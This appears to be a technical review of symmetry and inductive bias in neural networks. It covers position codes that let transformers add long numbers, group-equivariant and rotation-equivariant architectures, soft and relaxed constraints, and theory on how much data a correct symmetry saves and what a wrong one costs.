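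Transformers do not always learn arithmetic from the highest digit down. When trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the network learned the answer from both ends towards the middle. The way the network encodes positions also affects learning. With two common position encodings based on the distance between tokens, it still had not learned the units digit of four-number sums after two million training steps.

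### Why attention needs position information

Attention in a transformer takes a content-weighted average over tokens, and shuffling the tokens does not change this average. A network for arithmetic has to break that symmetry. Without position information, a single attention layer predicts the same first digit for 347 + 285 and 473 + 285, though the correct answers are 632 and 758.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Position Coupling* for any one-layer transformer that generates text. They calculate that, without position codes, such a network could answer at most 6.2% of three-digit sums correctly, and 0.13% of five-digit sums. Deeper networks can infer some position information, because each token receives information only from earlier tokens. But in the paper's experiments, even six-layer networks without position codes did not learn to add numbers much longer than those in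 training.

The standard way to encode token order is an absolute position code, which adds a learned vector to each token according to its place in the sequence. This works for lengths that occur in training. But the position of a units digit depends on how long the numbers are, and longer sums use positions whose vectors were never trained. Lee and colleagues' networks failed on numbers longer than those in training, and also struggled with a length in the middle of the range if the training data skipped it.

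Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, describe what an idealised network with absolute codes learns from unlimited training on n-digit sums:

f(a, b) = (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ).

A network trained on n-digit sums ignores every digit beyond the n-th, because in training the next column held at most a final carry. After training on three-digit sums, for example, it would answer 1,347 + 2,285 with 632 instead of 3,632.

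### Position codes tied to place value

In May 2024, two teams independently found much the same solution, which is to give digits with the same place value the same position code. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, call their version Abacus embeddings. They write every number with its lowest digit first and count positions from the start of each number. In 347 + 285 = 632, the digits 7, 5 and 2 get code 1, the digits 4, 8 and 3 get code 2, and the digits 3, 2 and 6 get code 3. The network can then find the digits in a column by matching their codes.

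This alone would not help with longer numbers, because they need higher codes that the network would not have been trained on. So during training, the count starts at a random value β between 1 and 100, the same for all numbers in a sum, and the j-th digit gets code β + j − 1. Short sums then train the codes that long sums need, and the network has to apply the same procedure wherever the count starts. In tests, the count starts at 1.

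McLeish and colleagues trained networks on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, using one graphics card for a day. When tested on longer numbers, up to 100 digits, a network using the codes got every digit right in 92.9% of sums. A network that also applied its layers repeatedly and received the input again at each layer reached 99.1%. Earlier methods had generalised to numbers about two and a half times as long as those in training.

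The other version, by Cho and colleagues, worked at up to 200 digits after training on up to 30, even with a single attention layer. The range grew with the training length, reaching 70 digits after training on up to 10, and 135 after training on up to 20. Cho and colleagues also prove that one layer with two attention heads (separate attention calculations run side by side) can in principle add numbers of over eight million digits, using only 64 numbers to represent each token. In a trained network of this shape, one head picked out the two digits to add and the other picked out the three digits that determine the carry, much as in the proof.

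Adding more numbers than in training is harder, because place value alone doesn't distinguish one number from another. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) therefore gave each digit a second position code that marks which number it belongs to. They also trained the network to write running totals before its answer. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201, which the network writes with their digits reversed, as 000, 750, 501 and 102. Each new total requires adding only two numbers, and the second code shows which two. The network needed both the second code and the running totals to handle the full range of problems. With the running totals but other position codes, networks failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

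| Task and codes | Longest in training | Longest reported success | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number addition, place-value code | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% |
| Many-number addition, two codes and running totals | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | At least 90% |
| Multiplication, three codes and intermediate steps | 10 × 10 digits | 20 × 15 digits | At least 78% |

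### What place-value codes assume

These codes build in the assumption that the same rule applies in every column, which is nearly enough for addition. Xu and colleagues show that a network trained on n-digit sums with such codes should fail on longer ones only when a carry must pass through at least n − 1 consecutive columns that each add up to 9. They put the probability of this below 1/10ⁿ⁻¹ for random digits.

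In multiplication, a digit of the answer can depend on all the lower digits of both numbers, so a fixed rule for a few neighbouring columns is not enough. This is why the multiplication result in the table needed intermediate steps as well as codes. For remainders, the number of digits that matter depends on the divisor. The remainder after division by 100 depends only on the last two digits, so a network can handle longer numbers even with absolute codes. The remainder after division by 101 depends on every digit, and neither absolute nor place-value codes let a network handle longer numbers.

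A position code can also help with one kind of length and hurt with another. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings gave 68.6% accuracy, against 55.3% for FIRE, a code based on the distance between tokens. FIRE did better when the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, with 21.4% against 9.7% for Abacus embeddings. Combining the two codes gave close to the better score in each case.

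The codes also set a fixed limit on length, because a network can use only those it has trained. With 20-digit numbers and random starts of up to 100, the codes run out at about 120 digits, which is also the length of the longest sums that McLeish and colleagues report solving after such training. Someone must also know in advance which tokens belong together. This is easy for columns of digits or the rows and columns of a grid, but ordinary text has no obvious alignment. Neither of the teams that introduced these codes tested them on natural language.

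In the extreme case, the designer aligns the digits outside the network. Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, trained a two-layer transformer only on sums of one- and two-digit numbers. A separate program then went through longer numbers from right to left, giving the network one pair of digits at a time along with its previous result, which showed whether to carry. The network made no errors in over a thousand sums of up to 1,000 digits. It never has to handle anything longer than in training, so this is not length generalisation in the same sense. Still, a tiny network was enough to add the digits one column at a time, which supports the view that lining them up is what makes long addition hard for transformers.

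## How symmetry is built into a network

Place-value codes lead a transformer to apply one rule in every column of a sum. A convolutional network also reuses one filter across an image, so if a cat moves ten pixels to the left, the network's response to it moves by the same amount. In both cases, the designer picks transformations whose effect on the right answer is known (often there is none) and restricts the network to functions whose output changes in that way.

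### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

A ring of six pixels can be turned by zero to five places, which gives six possible turns. Making two turns in a row has the same effect as one of the six, and one of the six undoes each turn. A set of transformations that combine and undo each other like this is called a group, and the number of transformations is the group's order, which is six here. The rotations of a molecule in space also form a group, which has infinite order.

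A group action specifies what each transformation does to a given kind of object. Rotating an experiment by 90° moves the pixels of its photograph, turns the arrow that represents a force and leaves the temperature unchanged. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. On the ring, the orbit of 100000 contains six patterns, while the orbit of 101010 contains only two because turning it by two places leaves it unchanged.

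Write gx for the result of applying the transformation g to the input x. A function f is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every g and x. The total brightness of the ring is invariant. A function is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x),

so transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. One example is the function that subtracts from each pixel the value of the next one. It maps (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1). If we turn the input by one place, to (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the function gives (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is the first output turned by one place. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the output.

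### Deriving convolution from shifts

A general linear layer that turns one ring of six values into another computes

yᵢ = Σⱼ W(i, j) xⱼ

and has 36 weights, one for each pair of an output and an input. Now require that turning the input by one place turns the output by one place. The value that was in pixel j is then in pixel j + 1, and its contribution to output i must appear at output i + 1. This works for all inputs only if

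W(i + 1, j + 1) = W(i, j),

counting positions around the ring. The rule links the 36 weights into six chains of six equal weights. One chain connects each pixel to the output at the same place, another connects each pixel to the output one place before it, and so on. Only six different numbers remain:

yᵢ = c₀xᵢ + c₁xᵢ₊₁ + … + c₅xᵢ₊₅.

This is a convolution with a filter as wide as the ring. If each output depends only on its own pixel and the two adjacent ones, c₂, c₃ and c₄ are zero, which leaves three weights.

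Weight sharing therefore comes from the symmetry, but the small filter comes from a separate assumption, locality. Locality without symmetry would leave 18 weights, three for each output. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) also lists the two as distinct biases of a convolutional layer. Symmetry can hold without locality. For instance, a rule about two distant objects in a photograph may be the same wherever the pair appears.

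Requiring invariance would restrict a linear layer much more. If a single output must stay the same when the ring turns, all six weights must be equal, so the layer can compute only a multiple of the total brightness. Designers therefore usually stack equivariant layers and make the output invariant only at the end. Between these layers they can apply a nonlinear function to each pixel separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Applying the same function to every pixel also commutes with turning the ring, so the network stays equivariant.

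The same derivation works for other groups. Requiring a layer to commute with every transformation in a group gives a set of linear equations in the layer's weights, so a computer can solve them for any group whose action is known.

### Group convolutions

Ordinary convolution has no built-in rotation symmetry, so a filter that detects vertical edges misses the same edges after a quarter turn. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended convolution to the group p4, which combines shifts with rotations by multiples of 90°, and to p4m, which adds mirror images.

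The first layer of a p4 network rotates each filter into four orientations and slides all four copies over the input image, producing four maps per filter. The four copies share one set of trainable weights. When the image makes a quarter turn, each map turns with it and takes the place of the map for the next orientation. A filter in the second layer covers all four maps, so rotating it means turning its patches and cycling their order. After the last layer, the network takes the maximum over the four orientations, which makes the output invariant to quarter turns.

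Building symmetry into a network this way requires extra computation. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters in their p4 networks to keep the number of weights about the same. Each layer still has twice as many input maps and twice as many output maps as in an ordinary network, so it does about four times as much arithmetic.

"Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks" (Cohen and Welling, 2016) compares networks trained on 10,000 handwritten digits in random orientations. Replacing ordinary convolutions with p4 convolutions, which apply each filter at four rotations 90 degrees apart, cut the test error from 5.03% to 2.28%. When the network took the maximum over orientations after every layer instead of only at the end, the error was 3.21%. Taking the maximum early discards information about how the parts of a digit are oriented relative to each other.

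On CIFAR-10, p4m convolutions reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%, even though objects in photographs are usually upright. The convolutions probably help because edges and textures occur in many orientations even when whole objects do not. A later rerun reported in *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) gave higher errors for both networks, 13.10% and 8.06%, but a larger gap between them.

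Group convolution needs a finite list of rotations. In the plane, the list can be as fine as computing resources allow. In three dimensions, the choice is very limited, as Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) explain in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*. Apart from groups based on a flat polygon, the only finite rotation groups are those of the Platonic solids, and the largest of these has 60 rotations.

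### Sets, graphs and attention

The items in a set have no order, so a network for sets should be symmetric under every reordering. If a linear layer on six items has to commute with all 720 reorderings, its 36 weights can take only two distinct values, one for the weights from each item to its own output and one for the weights from each item to the other outputs.

Graph networks apply this to objects joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. The input is a list of features for each node. In each layer, the same learned function computes a message for every link from the features of the two nodes and, for objects in space, their relative position. Each node then adds up or averages the messages it receives to get its new features. Renumbering the nodes only renumbers the outputs, and summing over all nodes at the end gives an invariant result. The amount of computation grows with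 the number of links.

Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that attention is the special case in which every node is linked to every other and the weights depend on content. The computation it requires therefore grows with the square of the number of tokens. Position codes break its permutation symmetry in networks that learn arithmetic.

### Features that rotate with the input

Since a molecule can rotate by any angle, a network cannot keep a separate copy of each feature for every rotation. The earliest solution gave the network only distances and angles, which do not change when the molecule rotates. But then the network cannot pass information about directions between atoms.

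Tensor field networks instead give each atom features that rotate with the molecule. A scalar, such as a charge, stays the same when the molecule rotates. A vector, such as a force, is three numbers that rotate with it. A feature of type l has 2l + 1 numbers. Scalars are type 0, vectors are type 1, and higher types describe finer dependence on direction.

Every operation has to respect these types. A layer can add two vectors or multiply a vector by a weight, but it cannot give the x and y components different weights. Applying ReLU to each component also breaks the symmetry, because it leaves (1, 1) unchanged but maps (−1, −1), the same vector after a half-turn, to (0, 0). These networks therefore compute a scalar and multiply the whole vector by it.

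To combine two vectors, a network can multiply each component of one by each component of the other, which gives nine products. It can then regroup these into one scalar (the dot product), one vector (the cross product) and one type-2 feature with five numbers. The Clebsch–Gordan product does the same for features of any two types.

The input is the type and position of each atom. In each layer, an atom uses the Clebsch–Gordan product to combine each neighbour's features with the direction to that neighbour, weighted by a learned function of distance. The output can be an invariant energy or a set of forces that rotate exactly with the molecule. If the network uses all feature types up to L, a straightforward implementation of the products takes time proportional to L⁶, so doubling L multiplies the time by 64. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe a reformulation that reduces this to L³, so doubling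 L multiplies the time by only eight.

### Orbit averaging and standard poses

Orbit averaging needs no special layers. It runs an ordinary network f on every version of the input and averages the results:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx),

where the sum runs over all transformations in the group and |G| is its order. F is invariant because x and any transformed copy of x have the same orbit, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order. For an equivariant output, each result has to be transformed back before averaging. The cost is |G| runs of the network, and for infinite groups the average can only be approximate. Some methods reduce the cost by averaging over a few transformations chosen to suit each input.

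Canonicalisation rotates each input to a standard pose before an ordinary network processes it. A small network or a fixed rule finds the input's orientation. If the output is a vector, the method rotates it back to match the original input. The main network runs only once per input, but finding the pose takes some extra computation.

The weak point is the choice of pose, because in general no continuous rule for choosing one exists, much as there is no continuous way to encode a rotation as a single angle. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of an almost perfect sphere whose pose depends on a tiny dent. Smoothing out the dent and making another elsewhere hardly changes the shape, but it can change the pose completely.

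A single pose for a whole molecule also makes two identical fragments look different if they point in different directions. Local canonicalisation avoids this by giving each atom its own coordinate axes, based on the positions of its neighbours. The network must then convert messages between atoms from the sender's axes to the receiver's. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) compared this method with Equiformer, a widely used tensor field network, on predicting the properties of small molecules. One version ran at 3.8 iterations per second against Equiformer's 0.8, but its error was 4% higher for polarisability and 80% higher for the dipole moment.

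### Soft constraints

The constructions so far are hard constraints, apart from approximate averages, and real symmetries are often imperfect. A pendulum can swing equally well in any vertical plane until the wind blows. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, introduced the method that Wilson later cited in favour of soft constraints. It replaces each constrained layer with a sum

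W = A + B,

where A must satisfy the symmetry and B can be any matrix. Training adds the penalty

‖A‖²/2σₐ² + ‖B‖²/2σᵦ²,

normally with σₐ larger than σᵦ, so large weights cost less in A than in B. On the ring, A would have six free numbers and B 36. If one pixel behaved differently from the others, B could correct for it while A handled the common pattern.

Finzi and colleagues compared soft and hard symmetry constraints on two simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum. As in the molecule tests that Wilson cites, the soft network matched the hard-constrained one when the symmetry was exact and beat it when the symmetry was approximate. For a pendulum in wind, it also beat an unconstrained network. When they built in a larger symmetry group than the system had, the hard-constrained network failed, but the soft one matched the unconstrained network.

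They used the same method to turn convolution into a soft constraint. The table shows classification error (%) on CIFAR-10 and squared error on four tabular datasets that they rearranged into images.

| Task | Fully connected | Soft convolution | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.61 | 12.62 | 12.03 |
| Energy | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Fertility | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Pendulum | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
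| Wine | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The soft network gets nearly all the benefit of convolution on photographs and avoids part of its harm on most of the tables. It still does slightly worse than a network without the bias on three of the four tables, though some of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Even a soft constraint can therefore worsen performance when it does not fit the data.

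Results for simulated robots were also mixed. Soft symmetry helped most of the robots learn to move from fewer trials, but made training unstable for a humanoid. For a four-legged robot, a network with soft symmetry predicted the next ten steps of motion with an error of 5.2%, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary network. The method also requires someone to identify which inputs are angles, velocities or forces, since these transform differently.

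Tests of approximate symmetry need to include transformations under which the symmetry fails. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) gives the example of a disturbance along one axis, which stays the same under rotations about that axis. If the data contained only those rotations, even a hard-constrained network could fit the data, and the test would not reveal the broken symmetry.

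### Relaxing a constraint during training

Networks with hard constraints can be difficult to train even when the symmetry is exact. Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, therefore add an unconstrained term to the layers and gradually remove it during training, so that the final network satisfies the constraint exactly. The mechanism is still unclear, but a common explanation is that the extra freedom lets training escape points where a constrained network would get stuck.

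Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, automate the schedule. Each layer computes

f_sym(x) + γ f_free(x),

where γ starts at 1. Training adjusts γ to reduce the error, but also pushes it towards zero, and the push grows the longer γ stays away from zero. On a task of predicting how charged particles move, a network trained this way on 5,000 examples matched a normally trained one with 9,000. Both final networks were equally constrained, so the saving came entirely from the training method.

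If the data violate the symmetry, γ may keep oscillating instead of settling at zero. This happened when Manolache and colleagues predicted the movements of a running person. A strictly equivariant network had an error of 35.3 with either training method, but a network allowed to remain partly unconstrained reached 23.8. One plausible reason is that gravity makes the vertical direction different from the others. For walking, the error fell only from 8.5 to 7.4, and relaxed training of the strict network was enough to reduce it to 7.9.

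An unconstrained path in every layer adds a lot of computation to training. In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026) instead add a position code to the input. The code does not rotate with the object, so it breaks the symmetry, and its strength falls to zero by the end of training. They tested this on classifying 3D objects from point clouds in random orientations.

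| Training method for VN-PointNet | Accuracy | Weights | Time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict constraint throughout | 67.5% | 2.0 million | 27.6 s |
| Temporary unconstrained paths | 74.0% | 9.0 million | 97.6 s |
| Temporary position code | 79.6% | 2.0 million | 27.9 s |

VN-DGCNN, a stronger network, reached 88.3% with strict training, and neither method added more than 0.3 percentage points. Relaxation seems to help most when the constrained network trains badly.

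This complicates the case for permanently soft constraints. A soft constraint may beat a hard one because the data violate the symmetry or only because the network is easier to train. To help separate the two explanations, Michaeli and colleagues used an image classifier that is almost exactly invariant when a photograph shifts and wraps around at the edges, a symmetry that real photographs do not have. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 70.6%. Accuracy rose to 71.4% with a permanent position code and 71.1% with a temporary one, so most of the gain came from easier training. Their results for forecasting smoke plumes show the same pattern, though the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. In the running task, however, relaxed training helped only when the final network was also free to break the symmetry.

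A permanent break in symmetry can also make a network depend on the orientation of its training data. In a test on upright 3D objects, a network that received each object's orientation as an extra input scored 88.0%, against 83.7% for a network with strict symmetry. When the objects were randomly rotated and the extra input did not include the rotation, the first network's accuracy fell to 14.8%, while the strict network stayed at 83.6%. A network with a temporary position code scored 84.6% both with and without the rotations.

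### Slower operations

Romero (2024), in *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases*, concludes that symmetry reduces the data and the number of weights a network needs but increases computation. Many equivariant networks also use specialised operations that run less efficiently on graphics processors, which are fastest at large matrix multiplications. Lippmann and Hamprecht add that there are fewer standard recipes for training these networks, so developers spend more time tuning and debugging them.

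An alternative is to train an ordinary network with a penalty for outputs that violate the symmetry. The network then satisfies the symmetry only approximately. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) reports that this approach matched or beat networks with built-in symmetry, while making predictions up to ten times faster and training up to 2.5 times faster.

### When the output must break a symmetry

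An equivariant function cannot give an output that is less symmetric than its input. If a transformation h leaves x unchanged, then

f(x) = f(hx) = h f(x),

so h must leave the output unchanged too. Suppose the six pixels of the ring are equally bright and the task is to select any one of them. Every turn leaves the input unchanged, so an equivariant network must give all six pixels the same output and cannot choose. The point cloud that looked the same after certain half-turns poses a similar problem. Each half-turn changes one correct rotation into another, so a strictly equivariant network cannot output any of them.

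The usual solution is to add an input that lacks the symmetry. Finzi and colleagues cite two examples. Some convolutional networks receive a grid of coordinates because they locate objects poorly without it, and some particle physics networks receive dummy inputs that mark the collision axis. If no answer is better than the others, the extra input can be random. For example, if each pixel of the uniform ring receives a random number, an equivariant network can select the pixel with the highest number, which gives each pixel a one-in-six chance of being chosen.

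## How much data a correct symmetry saves and what a wrong one costs

A network with built-in symmetry takes more computation but should need fewer examples. Early theory gave only upper limits on the error of symmetric learners, so it remained possible that ordinary learners do just as well. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, gave the first proof of a gain in generalisation greater than zero.

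### What averaging removes

Suppose the right answer for any number x is x², so x and −x always have the same answer, and a learner ends up with f(x) = x² + 0.5x. Averaging its outputs for x and −x leaves x², because the extra terms cancel. Every predictor splits in this way:

f = f̄ + f⊥,

where f̄ is the average of f over each orbit and f⊥ is the remainder, which averages to zero over each orbit. If all versions of an input are equally likely, f⊥ is uncorrelated with every invariant function, including the true answer. It therefore contributes nothing but error, and removing it lowers the expected squared error by exactly its own mean square:

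error(f) − error(f̄) = E[f⊥(x)²].

In the example, the gain is 0.25 if x has a standard normal distribution. The formula holds for any predictor, including a trained neural network, so under these conditions averaging over the group at test time cannot raise the expected squared error.

The size of f⊥ depends on the learner. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate it for linear regression with n examples, d inputs that follow a bell curve, and noise of variance σ². When n is greater than d + 1, the expected gain is

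σ² · a / (n − d − 1),

where a is the number of free weights that the symmetry removes. On the six-pixel ring, invariance leaves one free weight out of six, so a is 5. The gain is 0.5σ² with 17 examples and 0.05σ² with 107. Requiring invariance under all 720 reorderings of the pixels, rather than just the six turns, would give the same figures because a would still be 5. For a linear learner, then, the order of the group does not determine the gain.

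The proof assumes that all versions of an input are equally likely at test time. Suppose the true answer is |x|, the learner has learned f(x) = x, and all inputs are positive. The learner is always right, but averaging its outputs for x and −x gives zero for every input.

Trained networks can show a similar trade-off. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, networks learned to predict the effect of an action from examples in a limited range of orientations. To reach a target error within that range, an unconstrained network needed about 44 examples and an equivariant one about 120. Across all orientations, the equivariant network still needed about 120, while the unconstrained one had not reached the target with 512. The unconstrained network had seven times as many weights, which may explain part of its lead within the range.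 Still, built-in symmetry does not necessarily save data on orientations the training set already covers.

### How fast the error falls

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, work out how the gain depends on the group for a much broader class of functions. They prove that the risk, meaning the expected squared error beyond the noise, is proportional to

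(σ² · vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

Here n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the noise in their answers. M is the space of possible inputs, which must be smooth, bounded and without edges, like the surface of a sphere. M/G is M with each orbit shrunk to a single point, vol(M/G) is its volume, and d now stands for its dimension. The smoothness of the target is s, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated, and s must be greater than d/2. They also prove that, for the hardest targets of this kind, no other method improves on this rate by more than a constant factor.

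A finite group divides the volume by its order, so with a group of order 4, a thousand examples count as 4,000. If the inputs lie on a sphere and s is 2, the exponent is 2/3 with or without the group, and the risk bound falls by a factor of 4^(2/3), or about 2.5.

A continuous symmetry group can also lower the dimension d, which raises the scaling exponent. If the answer stays the same when a point on a sphere rotates about the vertical axis, only the point's latitude matters, so d falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and a hundredfold increase in data cuts the risk bound about 40-fold instead of 22-fold.

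These results are for kernel regression, which very wide networks resemble but ordinary ones may not. Most researchers are also interested in inputs with far more dimensions than a sphere. Tahmasebi and Jegelka give the example of point clouds, where symmetry under rotations and shifts lowers the dimension from 3m to 3m − 6 for m points. With 1,000 points, the dimension falls from 3,000 to 2,994, which hardly changes the exponent. The target would also have to be differentiable about 1,500 times.

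The predicted gain from a large finite group can also be misleading. For sets of ten items, the formula multiplies the number of examples by 10!, or about 3.6 million. This factor comes from counting how many independent functions are invariant, and the count is accurate only when it includes functions with very fine detail. Among linear functions of ten numbers, the symmetry only reduces the number of coefficients, including the constant, from 11 to two. A learner would need an enormous dataset before the full factor applied.

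Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, take a more practical approach that also covers transformations such as cropping, which cannot be undone and so do not form a group. They estimate the smallest number of examples that, together with their transformed versions, come close to every example in a dataset. A smaller number gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test error. They compared transformations on four image datasets. Changes of viewpoint gave the smallest number on the dataset of 3D objects, and cropping gave the smallest on the other three. Transformations with smaller numbers also tended to produce smaller gaps in trained networks.

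### Why fully connected networks need more examples

Any convolutional network is also a fully connected network with many weights set to zero and others set equal, so what the two can represent does not explain why convolutional networks need less data. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) attribute the difference to how training treats the inputs.

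Rotating the space of all possible images makes each new pixel value a mixture of the old ones. A fully connected network uses its input only through dot products with the first layer's weights, and rotating both the input and the weights leaves these products unchanged. If the starting weights follow a bell curve, they are equally likely to point in any direction, and each step of gradient descent rotates along with the data. Rotating all the training and test images in the same way therefore doesn't change the network's expected accuracy, even if it scrambles the images beyond recognition. Nothing built into the network favours the original version of a task over a rotated one, so it has to learn from the examples which version is right.

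Suppose each input has p positions, all zero except for one that holds either +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. The network's prediction can depend only on the dot products between the test input and the training inputs. If the test input's nonzero position was zero in every training input, these products are all zero and the prediction is no better than chance. With fewer than p/2 training examples, this happens for at least half of the test inputs, so the error is at least 25%. A network with one shared weight for all positions could learn the rule from a single example.

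The gap is larger in their main theorem. The inputs are p independent random numbers, and the label indicates whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. The number of examples needed grows as p² for a fully connected network but does not depend on p for a two-layer convolutional network. The growth is p² because the rotated versions of this rule include a different one for every rotation of a space with p/2 dimensions. When p is 1,000, specifying such a rotation takes about 125,000 numbers, and each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit.

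This theorem applies to ordinary gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, treats all reorderings of the pixels alike but not all rotations, and the proven gap is smaller. In one task, the network must tell two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with one black pixel between them. In a row of 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples for a 7/8 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or less. A convolutional network that fits five examples has a 7/8 chance of making no errors.

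*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) argues that convolution's advantage comes mainly from locality rather than weight sharing. In the paper's task, the label depends on a few adjacent bits at a fixed place in a long string, such as whether seven adjacent bits out of 100 contain an even number of ones. A fully connected network starts with no preference for adjacent bits, so the task is as hard for it as finding an arbitrary set of seven bits, of which there are 16 billion. The training signal is so weak at the start that gradient descent gets stuck unless the network is enormous. A convolutional network of moderate size learns the task, and so does a locally connected network, which has equally small filters but separate weights at each position.

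This proves that locality can be enough, but the pattern never moves, so the task could not have shown a benefit from weight sharing. The theorem is also about how large a network gradient descent needs, not how many examples.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, object that the task used by Li and colleagues doesn't resemble vision either, because it has no local pattern that can appear in different places. They analyse images of k patches with r pixels each. One randomly chosen patch contains a noisy signal, the others contain only noise, and the label is the sign of the signal. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the noise level, so only the ratios between its figures are meaningful.

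| Network | Examples needed | With 64 patches of 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | At most k + r | 80 |
| Locally connected | Between kr and k(k + r) | 1,024 to 5,120 |
| Fully connected | At least k²r | 65,536 |

When a task has a local pattern that moves, a fully connected network needs a factor of k more data to find where the patches are and another factor of k to learn the signal separately in each. Building in the patches (locality) removes the need to find them, and sharing weights lets the network learn the signal once. The proofs guarantee the same saving from each, a factor of kr/(k + r), which is about 13 in this example.

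### The error that a wrong symmetry makes unavoidable

If the true labels within an orbit differ, the best an invariant classifier can do is to choose the most common one and get the rest wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, turn this into a lower limit on the error, which no amount of data can remove:

error ≥ Σ [P(orbit) − P(most common label in the orbit)],

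where the sum runs over all orbits. In their example, a symmetry swaps two inputs that have different labels and occur 30% and 40% of the time. It also swaps two others that share a label. The classifier can be right about the last two and the 40% input, but must then be wrong on the remaining 30%.

For numerical answers, the lowest possible mean squared error on each orbit is the variance of the true answers within it. If two equally common versions of an input have the answers 2 and 6, the best single prediction is 4, with a squared error of 4. When the output should rotate with the input, the limit is the variance that remains after rotating each true answer back to a common orientation. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) gives the general formula.

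A symmetry can be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Turning a handwritten digit upside down leaves a 0 or an 8 unchanged but turns a 6 into a 9. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calculates the best accuracy a model with a built-in symmetry could reach in an experiment where the symmetry was right for a quarter of the inputs. The other three quarters belonged to orbits (sets of inputs related by the symmetry) with evenly split labels, so the limit was 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

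An upside-down 4 is not a digit, so invariance does not conflict with any label in the data. Wang and colleagues call this case extrinsic equivariance and show that it can harm learning, although earlier experiments had found that it can also help.

A wrong symmetry raises the learning curve's floor E, whereas a correct one lowers its coefficient A or raises its exponent, so a slightly wrong symmetry can still be worth having when data are scarce. Suppose an unconstrained learner has an error of m^(−1/2) after m examples, and a learner with an approximate symmetry of order 4 has an error of (4m)^(−1/2) + 0.01. The symmetric learner does better up to 2,500 examples and worse after that.

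### A controlled test of the exchange rate

Theorems about kernels predict that building in a symmetry group of order k reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about k. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested this on small neural networks. The inputs were points in a flat ring, and the labels alternated between yes and no around it, with 1 to 12 yes regions, or lobes. A pattern with k lobes looks the same after a turn of 360°/k, so the number of lobes is also the order of the rotation group.

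All the networks had 1,185 weights. The symmetric one averaged its outputs over all k correct rotations of a point. A control network averaged over the same number of rotations but spaced them at 70% of the correct angle. For three lobes, the correct rotations are 0°, 120° and 240°, and the wrong ones are 0°, 84° and 168°. The table gives the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. The sizes tested ran from 50 to 6,400, doubling each time.

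| Lobes | Correct rotations | No constraint | Wrong rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | Not reached |

Adly summarises the saving as an exchange rate, the slope of the saving against the number of lobes on log-log axes. At the predicted rate of 1.0, doubling the number of lobes would double the saving. At the estimated rate of 1.28, it would multiply the saving by about 2.4.

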